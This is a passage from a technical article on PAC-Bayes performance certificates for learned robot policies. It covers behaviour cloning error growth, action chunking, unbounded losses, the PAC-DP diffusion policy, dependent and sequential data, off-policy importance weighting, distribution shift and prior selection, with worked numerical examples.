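$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t.$$

The learner picks the correction $u_t$ and knows that $\rho$ is, say, 1.1, but $\xi$ could be $+1$ or $-1$. If the learner assumes $+1$ and corrects by $-1.1x_t$, the error disappears in one step when the assumption is right and more than doubles at every step when it is wrong. Any smooth policy is approximately a fixed multiple of $x_t$ near zero, and no multiple keeps the growth below a factor of 1.1 per step for both signs. An error of 0.001 could therefore grow to about 14 in 100 steps. This simplified system is unstable without correction, so the full proof uses a more elaborate, stable one.

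As policies trained on the difficult system, their error on held-out demonstrations fell, but their loss when controlling it rose. Random commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies, because the system was stable enough to settle by itself.

If the system itself may be unstable, the factor becomes $2^T$ in the worst case, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. But there are several ways out:

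- If the demonstrations cover the area around the usual path well enough, and the policy is smooth, ordinary behaviour cloning gives linear growth.
- Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, avoids exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback.
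- For other systems, they add noise while recording some of the demonstrations, so that the data show how the demonstrator recovers.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the benefit of chunks. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, the worst-case growth over $T$ steps is of order $2^T$ if the policy picks one action at a time and $(k+1)^{T/k}$ if it picks $k$ at a time. Over 100 steps, the growth is about $10^{30}$ for single actions, 26 billion for chunks of 10 and 2,601 for chunks of 50. When the commands are positions that the robot moves to directly, the growth is only about $T^2$ for single actions and $T^2/k$ for chunks.

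On a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, chunking raised the policies' average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%. On several of these tasks, policies with and without chunking had very different success rates but predicted held-out actions about equally well, so a certificate on prediction error would have been about the same for both.

An engineer who knows more about the robot can still convert action error into cost. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is stable with the learned policy in control, the extra cost is at most

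$$\frac{C_0(2+L)}{1-\rho}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,\|\hat u_t-u_t^*\|.$$

The sum adds the distances between the policy's and the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrator's states. $L$ bounds how sharply the policy's action changes with the state, $C_0$ describes how strongly a disturbance affects the system, and $\rho$ describes how slowly that effect fades. If $C_0=1$, $\rho=0.9$, $L=1$ and the average distance is 0.001, the limit over 100 steps is 3. But the engineer has to establish $C_0$ and $\rho$ for the learned policy, and can't determine them from the demonstrations, which show the system under the demonstrator's control.

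### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error and log loss also break an assumption of the PAC-Bayes proof, because they can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a policy's loss is 0 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 10,000 in the other one. Its expected loss is 10, but there is a 61% chance that 500 runs will all have a loss of 0. Without further assumptions, the engineer can't rule out a rare loss of that size or a far larger one.

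If the engineer knows that the loss never exceeds $B$, the standard theorem applies after dividing every loss by $B$. In this example $B$ is 10,000, so a certificate of 0.026 becomes a limit of 264 on the original scale, which is valid but 26 times the true value.

Clipping replaces every loss above 1 with 1. In the example, the clipped loss has a mean of 0.001, and the certificate of 0.026 correctly bounds it, but the original loss still has a mean of 10. Whether this matters depends on the task. Once the robot has dropped a mug, it may make no difference how far its hand was from the right place. Zhang and colleagues clip the distance between the policy's path and the demonstrator's at each step because a few runs might diverge without limit. This is reasonable when the task cost also has a maximum. For log loss, $1-e^{-\ell}$ is a better choice than clipping because it is always between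 0 and 1 and is still directly related to task cost.

The engineer can also keep the original loss and assume that very large values are rare. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use a theorem of this kind by Alquier and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $P$ satisfies

$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(1/\delta)+\Psi}{\lambda}, \qquad \Psi = \ln \mathbb E_{\pi\sim P_0}\mathbb E_S\Big[e^{\lambda(C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi))}\Big].$$

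For losses between 0 and 1, $\Psi$ is at most $\lambda^2/8N$, which gives the straight-line bound from earlier. For other losses, the engineer must bound $\Psi$ using what is known about the problem. Lemire Paquin and colleagues let each policy have its own maximum loss and average over the prior, so policies with huge losses have little effect on the bound if the prior makes them improbable enough.

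This flexibility makes the bound looser. For a policy with a single weight $w$, a loss whose absolute value is at most $|w|$, a standard normal prior and 500 data points, the limit on $\Psi$ becomes infinite once $\lambda$ reaches 22. With a KL divergence of 5 nats and 99% confidence, the best $\lambda$ below 22 adds 0.51 to the measured loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the straight-line bound adds only 0.098.

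Some PAC-Bayes bounds make a weaker assumption, needing only a limit on the average squared loss. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) lists examples by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári and by Haddouche and Guedj. Outside PAC-Bayes, *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) assumes even less for losses that are never negative. It limits only the average of the loss raised to some power $p$ between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite. But the data can't confirm any of these limits. In the example with the rare loss of 10,000, the average squared loss is 100,000, but most samples of 500 runs would give an estimate of zero.

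### PAC-DP

In PAC-DP, Yeganegi and colleagues add a PAC-Bayes penalty to the training of diffusion policies, which make several of these problems concrete. Training adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and a network learns to predict the noise from the corrupted sequence and the robot's observations. The denoising error is the squared error of this prediction. Yeganegi and colleagues replace most of the network's fixed weights with normal distributions and minimise

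$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat R\,K}{N}} + \frac{2K}{N}, \qquad K = w\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average denoising error on the training data. With $w=1$ and a loss between 0 and 1, this is a valid PAC-Bayes bound.

Their main comparison used five tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, with 140 demonstrations for training and 60 held out.

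| Task | Denoising error, standard | Denoising error, PAC-DP | Success, standard | Success, PAC-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.175 | 0.036 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Can | 0.106 | 0.021 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Square | 0.093 | 0.038 | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Transport | 0.062 | 0.022 | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| ToolHang | 0.065 | 0.013 | 40.1% | 73.8% |

Denoising error on the held-out demonstrations fell by more than half on every task. The success rate rose sharply on ToolHang, which requires a long series of precise movements, but fell on Square and Transport. Yeganegi and colleagues say this is to be expected because their objective concerns denoising, not success. Denoising error is also a poor guide to which tasks are hard. The standard policy had its highest error on Lift, where it almost never failed, and nearly its lowest on ToolHang, where it failed most often.

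The penalty seems useful for training. On PushT, a task outside Robomimic, the standard policy's held-out error rose late in training and its success rate fell to 86.1%, while PAC-DP reached 93.7%. When Yeganegi and colleagues tuned the settings for each task, PAC-DP also did slightly better than the standard policy on Square (94.5% against 93.1%) and Transport (80.6% against 79.5%), and its success rate on ToolHang rose to 85.8%, against 64.3% for the standard policy. With only 20 demonstrations, PAC-DP raised success on Can from 78.1% to 90.6%. A version with random weights but no penalty gained less in most of these tests.

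The objective is still not a certificate, because the theorem requires the full KL divergence and training multiplied it by a small coefficient $w$, which was $10^{-4}$ for the main PushT run and $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$ for Robomimic. Under the prior, each network weight usually had a standard deviation of 0.011. Moving one weight's mean by that much adds half a nat to the divergence, so moving 140 of them that far adds 70 nats. The last term of the bound then exceeds 1 if each of the 140 demonstrations counts as one data point, but with $w=10^{-5}$ those 70 nats add only 0.0007 to the training objective. Training with $w=1$ is unlikely to help, because Yeganegi and colleagues found that larger values of $w$ consistently made the Robomimic policies worse by keeping the posterior too close to the prior.

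They also leave the loss unclipped, on the grounds that it drops below 1 early in training. But the theorem requires every individual loss to be at most 1, and an average below 1 doesn't guarantee that. The average could be 0.013 even if one case in 1,000 had a loss of 10.

Finally, they deploy the posterior mean, while the theorem covers policies drawn at random from the posterior. Lemire Paquin and colleagues work out exactly what this substitution adds to the bound. Write $\bar\pi$ for the policy at the posterior mean. The extra term is

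$$\big[C(\bar\pi)-C(P)\big]-\big[\hat C(\bar\pi)-\hat C(P)\big],$$

which compares the mean policy's advantage or disadvantage on future data with the one on the sample. They prove that it shrinks as the sample grows if the loss and the network are smooth enough. PAC-DP's posterior is narrow, so the term may well be small, but the engineer would have to bound it before claiming a certificate for the deployed policy.

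Yeganegi and colleagues also ran PAC-DP on a real robot arm, which succeeded in all 200 trials. For each of four tasks, they generated five trajectories and executed each one ten times without feedback. The trials therefore show that the arm could reliably repeat 20 successful movements, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the policy would succeed from a new starting position.

The engineer could still compute a valid certificate for a policy trained this way by clipping the loss, restoring the full KL divergence and drawing the weights at random, because the theorem holds for any posterior. The certificate would limit only the clipped denoising error, and the limit would probably be vacuous. Even a tight limit would be little guide to the success rate without a theorem that connects the two. On Transport, the success rate fell by six percentage points while the denoising error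 fell by almost two-thirds.

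## What data does the guarantee need?

The size of a PAC-Bayes certificate depends on $N$, the number of independent observations, which is easy to overstate with demonstrations. Suppose an engineer has 140 demonstrations of 100 steps each. Every step starts where the previous one ended, in the same room and with the same demonstrator, so the steps within a demonstration are not independent and $N$ is 140. With a KL divergence of 20 nats and $\delta$ at 1%, the square-root form of the bound then adds 0.31 to the measured loss. Wrongly counting all 14,000 steps as independent would reduce this to 0.033.

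The smaller figure can easily be wrong. Suppose a policy always passes obstacles on the left, so that it disagrees with the demonstrator at every step of 30% of demonstrations and at no step of the others. Its true error rate per step is 30%. In about 20% of datasets of 140 demonstrations, the measured rate plus 0.033 would be below 30%, although the bound is supposed to fail in at most 1% of them. Recording more steps per demonstration would not help, because the 100 steps in each one are either all errors or all correct.

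### Fifty mugs or five hundred?

The same question arises for the mug certificate, which used 500 environments. Ren and colleagues started with 50 mugs from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. They split these into sets for demonstrations, certification and testing, but they don't report the size of each set. They then randomly rescaled the mugs to make many more, and varied each mug's mass and position.

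If we treat the base shapes as fixed, the 500 environments are independent, and the certified failure rate of at most 7.0% holds for new rescalings of those shapes. For mugs with new shapes, each base shape counts as one observation, and there were fewer than 50. The 7.0% bound implies a measured failure rate of about 2%. With that rate and the earlier KL divergence of 3.7 nats, the bound would be about 30% for 40 base shapes and about 51% for 17.

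The policy may be much better than that. It succeeded in 98.4% of tests on mugs made from shapes in neither of the other two sets. But those tests also reused a small number of shapes, so they are weaker evidence about mugs in general than tests on 500 different mugs would be.

What counts as one observation depends on what will be new when the robot is in use. All the navigation environments were in one simulated home, so $N$ is 1 for a claim about new homes, and the bound is vacuous. If a hospital robot will lift new patients, 50 lifts of one patient count as one observation.

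### Data collected in sequence

An engineer may want to look at the results before choosing the next room to test or deciding whether to stop. The observations are then no longer independent. PAC-Bayes can allow for this because its proof uses independence only in the first step. Alquier points out that a similar inequality for dependent data could replace the one used there.

Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits*, obtained such inequalities using martingales, the fair games that appeared earlier in the argument about a gambler's wealth. Let $c_t(\pi)$ be the cost of policy $\pi$ in environment $t$, and $\bar c_t(\pi)$ its expected cost there given everything that happened before. For a number $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance, the quantity

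$$M_n(\pi) = \exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{t=1}^n \big(\bar c_t(\pi)-c_t(\pi)\big) - \frac{n\lambda^2}{8}\Big)$$

starts at 1 and never rises on average, however the engineer picks the next environment. The same is true of its average over the prior. By Ville's inequality, that average ever reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. The change of measure from the ordinary proof then gives, for every $n$ and every posterior $P$ at once,

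$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \bar c_t(P) \le \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n c_t(P) + \frac{\lambda}{8} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

Bounds that hold at every sample size are called anytime-valid. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states an anytime-valid bound for martingales and credits it to Wang and colleagues. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas developed a general method for deriving such bounds.

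With a measured cost of 0.02, a KL divergence of 5 nats and $\lambda = 0.392$, the bound after 500 environments is 0.118, the same value the straight-line bound gave for independent data. The engineer can also stop after 100 environments with a bound of 0.314, or continue to 2,000 and get 0.081.

The left side of the inequality is the average expected cost in the environments the engineer chose. If the engineer picked cluttered rooms more often because the robot had trouble there, the bound applies to that mixture of rooms, not the mixture the robot will meet in use. Weighting can correct this if the engineer chooses rooms at random with known probabilities. Suppose 20% of rooms in use are cluttered, but the engineer picks a cluttered one 60% of the time. Multiplying costs by 1/3 in cluttered rooms and by 2 in tidy ones restores the right average. A weighted cost can be as high as 2 instead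 of 1, which doubles the amount the square-root bound adds to the measured cost.

*PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin et al., 2011) suggests importance-weighted sampling of this kind as one use of its results. It also proves that the expected value of any convex function is no higher for a suitable dependent sequence than for independent coin flips. The binary KL form therefore also holds, as long as each policy's expected cost is the same in every round regardless of what happened before.

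### One long recording

A warehouse robot may run for days without a reset, so the engineer has one long recording rather than separate episodes. If the next state depends only on the current one, the states form a Markov chain. If the influence of past states also fades over time, observations far apart in the recording are nearly independent.

Karagulyan and Alquier (2025), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, measure the speed of forgetting with the pseudo-spectral gap $g$. It is 1 for independent data and close to 0 for a chain that forgets slowly. For $n$ steps and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

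$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \frac{2\lambda\big(1+\frac{1}{ng}\big)}{n-10\lambda} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda g},$$

where $\lambda$ is fixed in advance and lies between 0 and $n/10$.

Suppose a demonstrator works for 14,000 steps without a break, and the loss is how often the policy would have acted differently. With a KL divergence of 20 nats, 99% confidence and the best $\lambda$, the bound adds 0.20 to the measured loss if $g$ is 0.5 and 0.55 if $g$ is 0.1. Even when $g$ is 1, it adds 0.14. The ordinary straight-line bound for independent data adds only 0.03, so part of the looseness comes from the proof.

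Karagulyan and Alquier note that $g$ is at least $1/(2t)$, where $t$ is the chain's mixing time, the number of steps after which its starting point hardly matters. If $t$ is 5, $g$ is at least 0.1, but if $t$ is 50, $g$ is guaranteed only to be at least 0.01, and using that value makes the bound vacuous. A car that records ten steering commands a second takes 50 steps in five seconds, about the length of one lane change.

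The engineer also has to know $g$. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data assumed a limit on some constant like $g$. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that an engineer who assumes $g$ is at least 0.1 gets a wrong bound if $g$ is actually 0.05 and a needlessly loose one if it is 0.9. They show how to estimate $g$ from the data when the number of states is finite, and in their simulations the resulting bound was nearly as tight as the one computed with the true value. The estimate becomes less reliable as the rarest state gets rarer.

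In October 2026, Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026), in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, extended this to states described by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The chain's transition probabilities must vary smoothly, and the chain must be able to get from any state to any other within some fixed number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of their estimate shrinks as

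$$n^{-\min(1/2,\;2/(d+2))},$$

and they prove that no method can do better in general. With one or two numbers, halving the error takes four times as much data. A robot arm described by seven joint angles and seven speeds has $d=14$, and halving the error takes about 256 times as much. The intervals they build from this estimate are also no longer strictly valid at every finite sample size.

A chain that can get stuck violates these assumptions. If the robot drops its only mug and can't pick it up, it never returns to the earlier states, however long the recording runs.

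### A certificate that updates during training

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) uses mixing times to certify policies learned by trial and error. Its algorithm, PB-SAC, adds a PAC-Bayes bound to soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. PB-SAC does not learn from a demonstrator, but a similar bound could apply to an imitated policy if the engineer can run it.

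For $N$ independent runs of $T$ steps, with rewards between 0 and $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$V(P) \ge \hat V(P) - \sqrt{\frac{r^2(1-\gamma^{2T})}{N(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

$V$ is the expected return and $\hat V$ its estimate from the runs. The factor $\tau$ is a scaled mixing time. Let $t(\varepsilon)$ be the number of steps after which the chain's starting state changes the probability of any later event by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

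$$\tau = \inf_{0\le\varepsilon<1}\; t(\varepsilon)\left(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

which is always at least 4. If the influence of the starting state halves every 12 steps, $\tau$ is about 110.

In their experiments, PB-SAC collected 100 fresh runs of 500 steps after every 20,000 training steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is then 99. For a KL divergence of 20 nats, the amount that the bound subtracts depends on $\tau$ as follows:

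| Mixing factor $\tau$ | Amount subtracted from the estimated return |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7 |
| 110 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 107 |

The runs are independent, so an engineer could ignore the mixing time and treat each run as a single observation with a return between 0 and 99. The ordinary square-root bound then subtracts 35. The new bound is tighter only if $\tau$ is below about 110, and only the new bound requires knowing $\tau$.

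Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from how long rewards stay correlated, and check the result against other signals, such as features of the state. They acknowledge that underestimating it makes the certificate overconfident, so they start from a cautious value and never lower it. This reduces the risk but can't remove it, because correlations within one run wouldn't show a gripper wearing out over thousands of runs.

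Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on four simulated walking and running robots. Its returns were competitive with ordinary soft actor-critic, and the plotted certificates rose as the policies improved. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the certificates became informative within 100,000 steps. They also tried fixed mixing values from 1 to 1,000 on this robot and judged the certificates still meaningful at the high end. According to the formula, that requires a KL divergence below about 17 nats, because above that, the amount subtracted would exceed the largest possible return. PB-SAC keeps the divergence small by repeatedly moving the prior towards the posterior.

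A million training steps produce 50 certificates, each with 90% confidence. An engineer who stops training when a good one appears needs 90% confidence that all 50 hold at once. Dividing $\delta$ by 50 achieves this and adds 3.9 nats, which raises the amount subtracted at $\tau=110$ from 35 to 38. The certificate still covers only new runs of the same robot in the same simulated world.

### Can logged data replace running the policy?

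Running an untested policy may be dangerous, while recordings of the demonstrator already exist. But a log shows what happened when the demonstrator was in control, and as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, different policies produce different distributions of trajectories. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each logged run the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

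where $\pi$ is the policy to be evaluated and $\pi_b$ is the one that produced the log. The weight compares how likely the two policies were to choose the recorded actions. The world's responses have the same probabilities under both, so they cancel. If the log records whether each run succeeded, the average of $w$ over all runs, counting failed ones as 0, is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's success rate.

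This works only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that the policy might take, a condition called coverage. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes coverage as the main constraint on learning from a fixed dataset. Where coverage fails completely, no amount of data can guarantee an improved policy without further assumptions. For example, if every driver in the log stopped at every crossing, the log has no data on what happens when a car drives through.

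Even with full coverage, the weights can vary too much to be useful. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps and takes the first 80% of the time, while the new policy takes it 90% of the time. The weights average 1, but a typical run has a weight of around 0.01, and a few have weights in the hundreds or thousands. Their variance is $1.0625^{100}-1$, or about 428. Even if the new policy always succeeds, its success rate estimated from 500 runs would have a standard error of 0.93.

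Capping the weights limits this variance, and Zitouni and colleagues point out that it is safe when returns can't be negative. The cap can then only lower the estimated return, so a lower bound on return remains valid. With costs, a cap could make failures look less costly than they are, so the engineer should bound the success rate from below instead. Capping also discards evidence. In the example, capping the weights at 1 reduces their average to about 0.15. With a KL divergence of 5 nats and 99% confidence, the square-root bound then certifies a success rate of only about 4% for a perfect policy.

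PB-SAC also uses importance weights, because it evaluates policies drawn from the posterior on runs collected with another policy. The proof that capping is safe doesn't cover the weights in PB-SAC's code, which are normalised against each other. A run that the new policy would almost never produce can get a large normalised weight if the other runs are even less likely. The proof of the main bound also assumes that changing one step affects the result only through that step's discounted reward, but with importance weights, changing one action changes the weight of the whole run. Treating each weighted run as a single observation would avoid this problem but loosen the bound.

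Importance weighting is simpler for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state. Every $\pi_b$ in the formula is then 1, and for discrete actions the weight is $e^{-\ell}$, the probability from the previous section that the policy reproduces the whole demonstration. The weight can't exceed 1, so the engineer doesn't need to cap it. Coverage isn't needed either, because the estimate counts runs that the demonstrator would never produce as failures.

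Suppose 500 demonstrations all succeeded and the policies in the posterior reproduce them with an average probability of 98%. With a KL divergence of 5 nats, the engineer can certify a success rate of at least 92.9% without running any of the policies. However, this bound counts only successes that come from copying the demonstrator. A policy that grasps mugs more reliably than the demonstrator, but in a different way, would get a certified success rate near zero.

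Human demonstrators vary their actions, and nobody records the probability of each action. Estimating these probabilities requires a model of the demonstrator, so the bound again depends on the model being right. For discrete actions, the engineer can safely set every $\pi_b$ to 1, which can only lower the weights. In the example with 100 choices, the average weight would then be $0.74^{100}$, which is less than one in a trillion.

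An alternative is to learn a value function, which estimates the return from each state, and bound its error. *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2011) does this starting from the Bellman error, the difference between a state's estimated value and the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. This avoids multiplying 100 probability ratios together, but small errors add up over the run. According to Zitouni and colleagues, the amount of data required grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, a factor of 100 million when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Karagulyan and Alquier add that the bounds contain constants that are unknown in practice, which describe how quickly the Markov chain's state stops depending on its earlier states.

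### When the robot meets a different world

So far, the environments in the sample have come from the distribution the robot will face in use. Majumdar and colleagues relax this assumption. Let $D$ be the training distribution and $D'$ the one in use, and suppose that $\mathrm{KL}(D'\,\|\,D)$ is at most $B$. The policy's failure rates under the two distributions can't differ by more than this, as measured by the binary KL divergence. If $c$ is the ordinary certificate, the failure rate in use is therefore at most the largest $c'$ that satisfies

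$$\mathrm{kl}(c'\,\|\,c) \le B.$$

For the earlier certificate of 0.071, the correction gives:

| Assumed limit $B$, in nats | Corrected certificate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.62 |

Majumdar and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated ground robot that steers between cylinders. Small obstacles were more common in training than in testing, and the average radius differed by 11 cm. They had chosen both distributions, so they could calculate the divergence, 0.0819 nats. With 1,000 training environments, they certified a collision rate of at most 23.8% under the new distribution, and the true rate was about 8.0%.

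They also trained and certified policies directly on the new distribution. With only 500 environments, the certificate was 17.0%, better than the 18.5% they got with 10,000 environments from the old distribution. An engineer who can sample from the right distribution should do so, and the correction is for cases where this isn't possible.

In those cases the engineer has to assume a value for $B$, because the training data contain no information about $D'$. Without further assumptions, a finite sample of the new environments can't give an upper limit on the divergence either. The divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes any kind of environment that never occurs in training. Suppose 0.5% of homes have a glass door and none of the simulated ones do. An engineer who inspects 100 homes has a 61% chance of seeing no glass door.

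Simulation makes this problem worse. In the box-pushing experiment, three of the 15 real boxes were heavier than any simulated one, so the divergence was infinite and no finite $B$ was correct. Engineers often randomise the simulator's physics as a precaution, for example by drawing the friction from a wide range, but a real table has one value of friction or a narrow spread. If the simulated values are uniform and the real ones are uniform over a tenth of that range, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, and the corrected certificate is about 0.95. In this case each real value is ten times as common as in simulation, so the failure rate is at most ten times as high, which gives a slightly better bound of 0.71.

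The correction also assumes that a policy has the same cost in the same environment under both distributions. A simulator can violate this assumption even when it draws mugs and boxes in the right proportions. The engineer then has to measure the gap between real and simulated costs with paired runs, as Badithela and colleagues did. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about how often the two results differ, requires about 4,200 pairs to estimate the average gap to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. Fewer pairs are enough if the simulated result usually matches the real one, but an engineer with 4,200 real runs could certify the policy from those runs alone.

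## How should the prior be chosen?

An engineer who can't get more environments can still improve a certificate by choosing a better prior. If the prior is fixed independently of the certifying data, a poor choice can loosen a PAC-Bayes certificate but can't invalidate it, whereas a wrong prior can make a Bayesian bound's stated confidence false.

The certificate can get looser even as the policies get better. Majumdar and colleagues used 100 environments and 50 hand-written steering rules to certify a collision rate of at most 17.8% for a simulated ground robot. They then let ten numbers in the steering rule vary freely, with a normal prior centred on one hand-written rule. The true collision rate fell from about 8.7% to 7.5%, but the certified bound rose to 22.4%.

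### What a narrow posterior costs

Bayesian learners tend to produce narrow posteriors. Suppose a policy has ten adjustable numbers, each with a standard normal prior, and the learner treats 10,000 recorded steps as independent measurements of each number with variance 1. The posterior for each number then has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Suppose also that each posterior mean is 1. The engineer can put this posterior straight into the PAC-Bayes bound, because the theorem covers every posterior, but its KL divergence from the prior is

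$$10\times\tfrac12\big(1^2+0.01^2-1-\ln 0.01^2\big)\approx 46\text{ nats}.$$

Moving the means accounts for 5 of these nats and narrowing for the other 41. With 500 environments and $\delta$ at 1%, the square-root form adds 0.23 to the measured cost. The table shows the effect of other widths, assuming the measured cost stays at 0.02.

| Posterior standard deviation | KL, in nats | Added by the square-root form | Certificate, binary KL form |
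|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.177 | 0.113 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 0.233 | 0.159 |
| 0.001 | 69 | 0.278 | 0.202 |

Narrowing the posterior from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1 adds 18 nats to the KL divergence, and each further tenfold narrowing adds 23. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the engineer would need about 2,060 environments to bring the added amount down to 0.116. The increase in KL divergence is the same whether the learner had good reason to be confident or had counted every choice five times.

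The engineer can also use the Bayesian posterior as the PAC-Bayes prior. If it came from demonstrations that are independent of the certifying environments, keeping it unchanged adds no KL penalty, and the certificate is 0.057. But the demonstrations may have made the learner too confident. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01, moving each of the ten means by 0.05 adds a KL penalty of 125 nats and raises the certificate to 0.29. With a standard deviation of 1, the same move adds only about 0.01 nats. Correcting the policy under an overconfident prior can therefore make the certificate much looser, although it stays valid.

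The number of adjustable quantities matters as much as the width. At 4.6 nats each, a network's 14,000 weights would total about 64,000 nats. This is why Ren and colleagues froze their network and adjusted only five or ten latent numbers. The certificate is valid if they froze the network before seeing any of the environments used for certification, but freezing limits the robot to behaviours the network can already produce.

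### A prior that has seen the data

Dziugaite and Roy (2018) point out in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that the prior may depend on the data distribution but not on the sample itself. An engineer who knows that most mugs have handles can use that knowledge, but the independence rule forbids choosing a prior because it did well on the 500 certifying mugs.

Suppose a million candidate policies fail independently of one another, each with a true failure rate of 10%. In 500 environments, the luckiest policy will fail about 21 times. If the engineer then puts the whole prior on that policy and uses the same distribution as the posterior, the KL divergence is zero and the binary KL form gives a bound of 8.9%. This bound is false because it is below the true rate, and practically every sample would produce the same error. A uniform prior over the million policies, fixed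 beforehand, would raise the KL divergence to 13.8 nats and give a correct bound of 13%.

The same mistake can happen gradually. An engineer computes a certificate, finds it disappointing, retrains the prior with different settings and computes another certificate on the same environments. After 20 attempts, the best certificate no longer has 99% confidence. If the engineer wrote down all 20 priors in advance, dividing $\delta$ by 20 restores that confidence. This adds 3 nats to the bound's complexity term, which would raise a certificate of 0.071 to 0.078. If the results from the first prior influenced the design of the second, this correction doesn't work and the engineer needs new environments.

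Pretrained models add another risk. If a robot's network was trained on a public collection of 3D objects, and the engineer certifies the robot on objects from that collection, the prior may already depend on those objects.

### Demonstrations and invented worlds

Ren and colleagues learned their prior from demonstrations, and the certificate is still valid as long as it is computed on fresh environments. A prior can also come from a simulator. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) used a generative model, a program that produces obstacle courses or objects, to create 50 synthetic datasets of 50 environments each. They trained one policy on each dataset and gave the 50 policies equal prior probability. They then chose the posterior probabilities by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound on a separate set of "real" environments, which were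 also simulated in these experiments. The KL divergence can't exceed $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats, even though each drone policy is a network with about 14,000 weights.

Their theorem also allows the engineer to adjust the generator itself. Let $Q_0$ be the prior distribution over synthetic datasets, $Q$ the posterior one, and $A$ a training procedure that always produces the same policy from the same dataset. Then

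$$\mathrm{KL}\big(A(Q)\,\|\,A(Q_0)\big)\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0),$$

where $A(Q)$ is the distribution over policies that results from training on datasets drawn from $Q$. Training can merge two datasets into one policy but can't split one dataset into two, so it never increases the divergence. The engineer can therefore charge for the change in the generator and ignore how the network's weights changed. The generator doesn't have to be realistic, but the engineer can't tune it on the certifying environments.

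The drone experiment simulated flight through a tunnel with 23 cylindrical obstacles. The loss was the share of 12 planned manoeuvres that the drone failed to complete before a collision. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with Veer and Majumdar's earlier method, which used some of the real environments to learn a prior and the rest to certify the policy.

| Real environments | Certified cost, generative model | True cost | Certified cost, splitting the data | True cost |
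|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% | 18.4% |

The comparison somewhat favours the generative model, because its obstacles differed from the real ones only in number and had the same distributions of size, position and orientation. Agarwal and colleagues tried six generators, with between 10 and 30 obstacles, and the table gives the results for 30. They don't mention a correction for picking the best of six. Dividing $\delta$ by six would add 1.8 nats and raise the first certificate from 20.9% to about 21.5%, so the advantage would remain.

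The bounds generally improved as the generator added more obstacles, even beyond the true number of 23, presumably because crowded courses taught the drone to fly more carefully. Assuming 30 obstacles would give a Bayesian the wrong model of the world, but it produced a better PAC-Bayes prior than assuming the true number.

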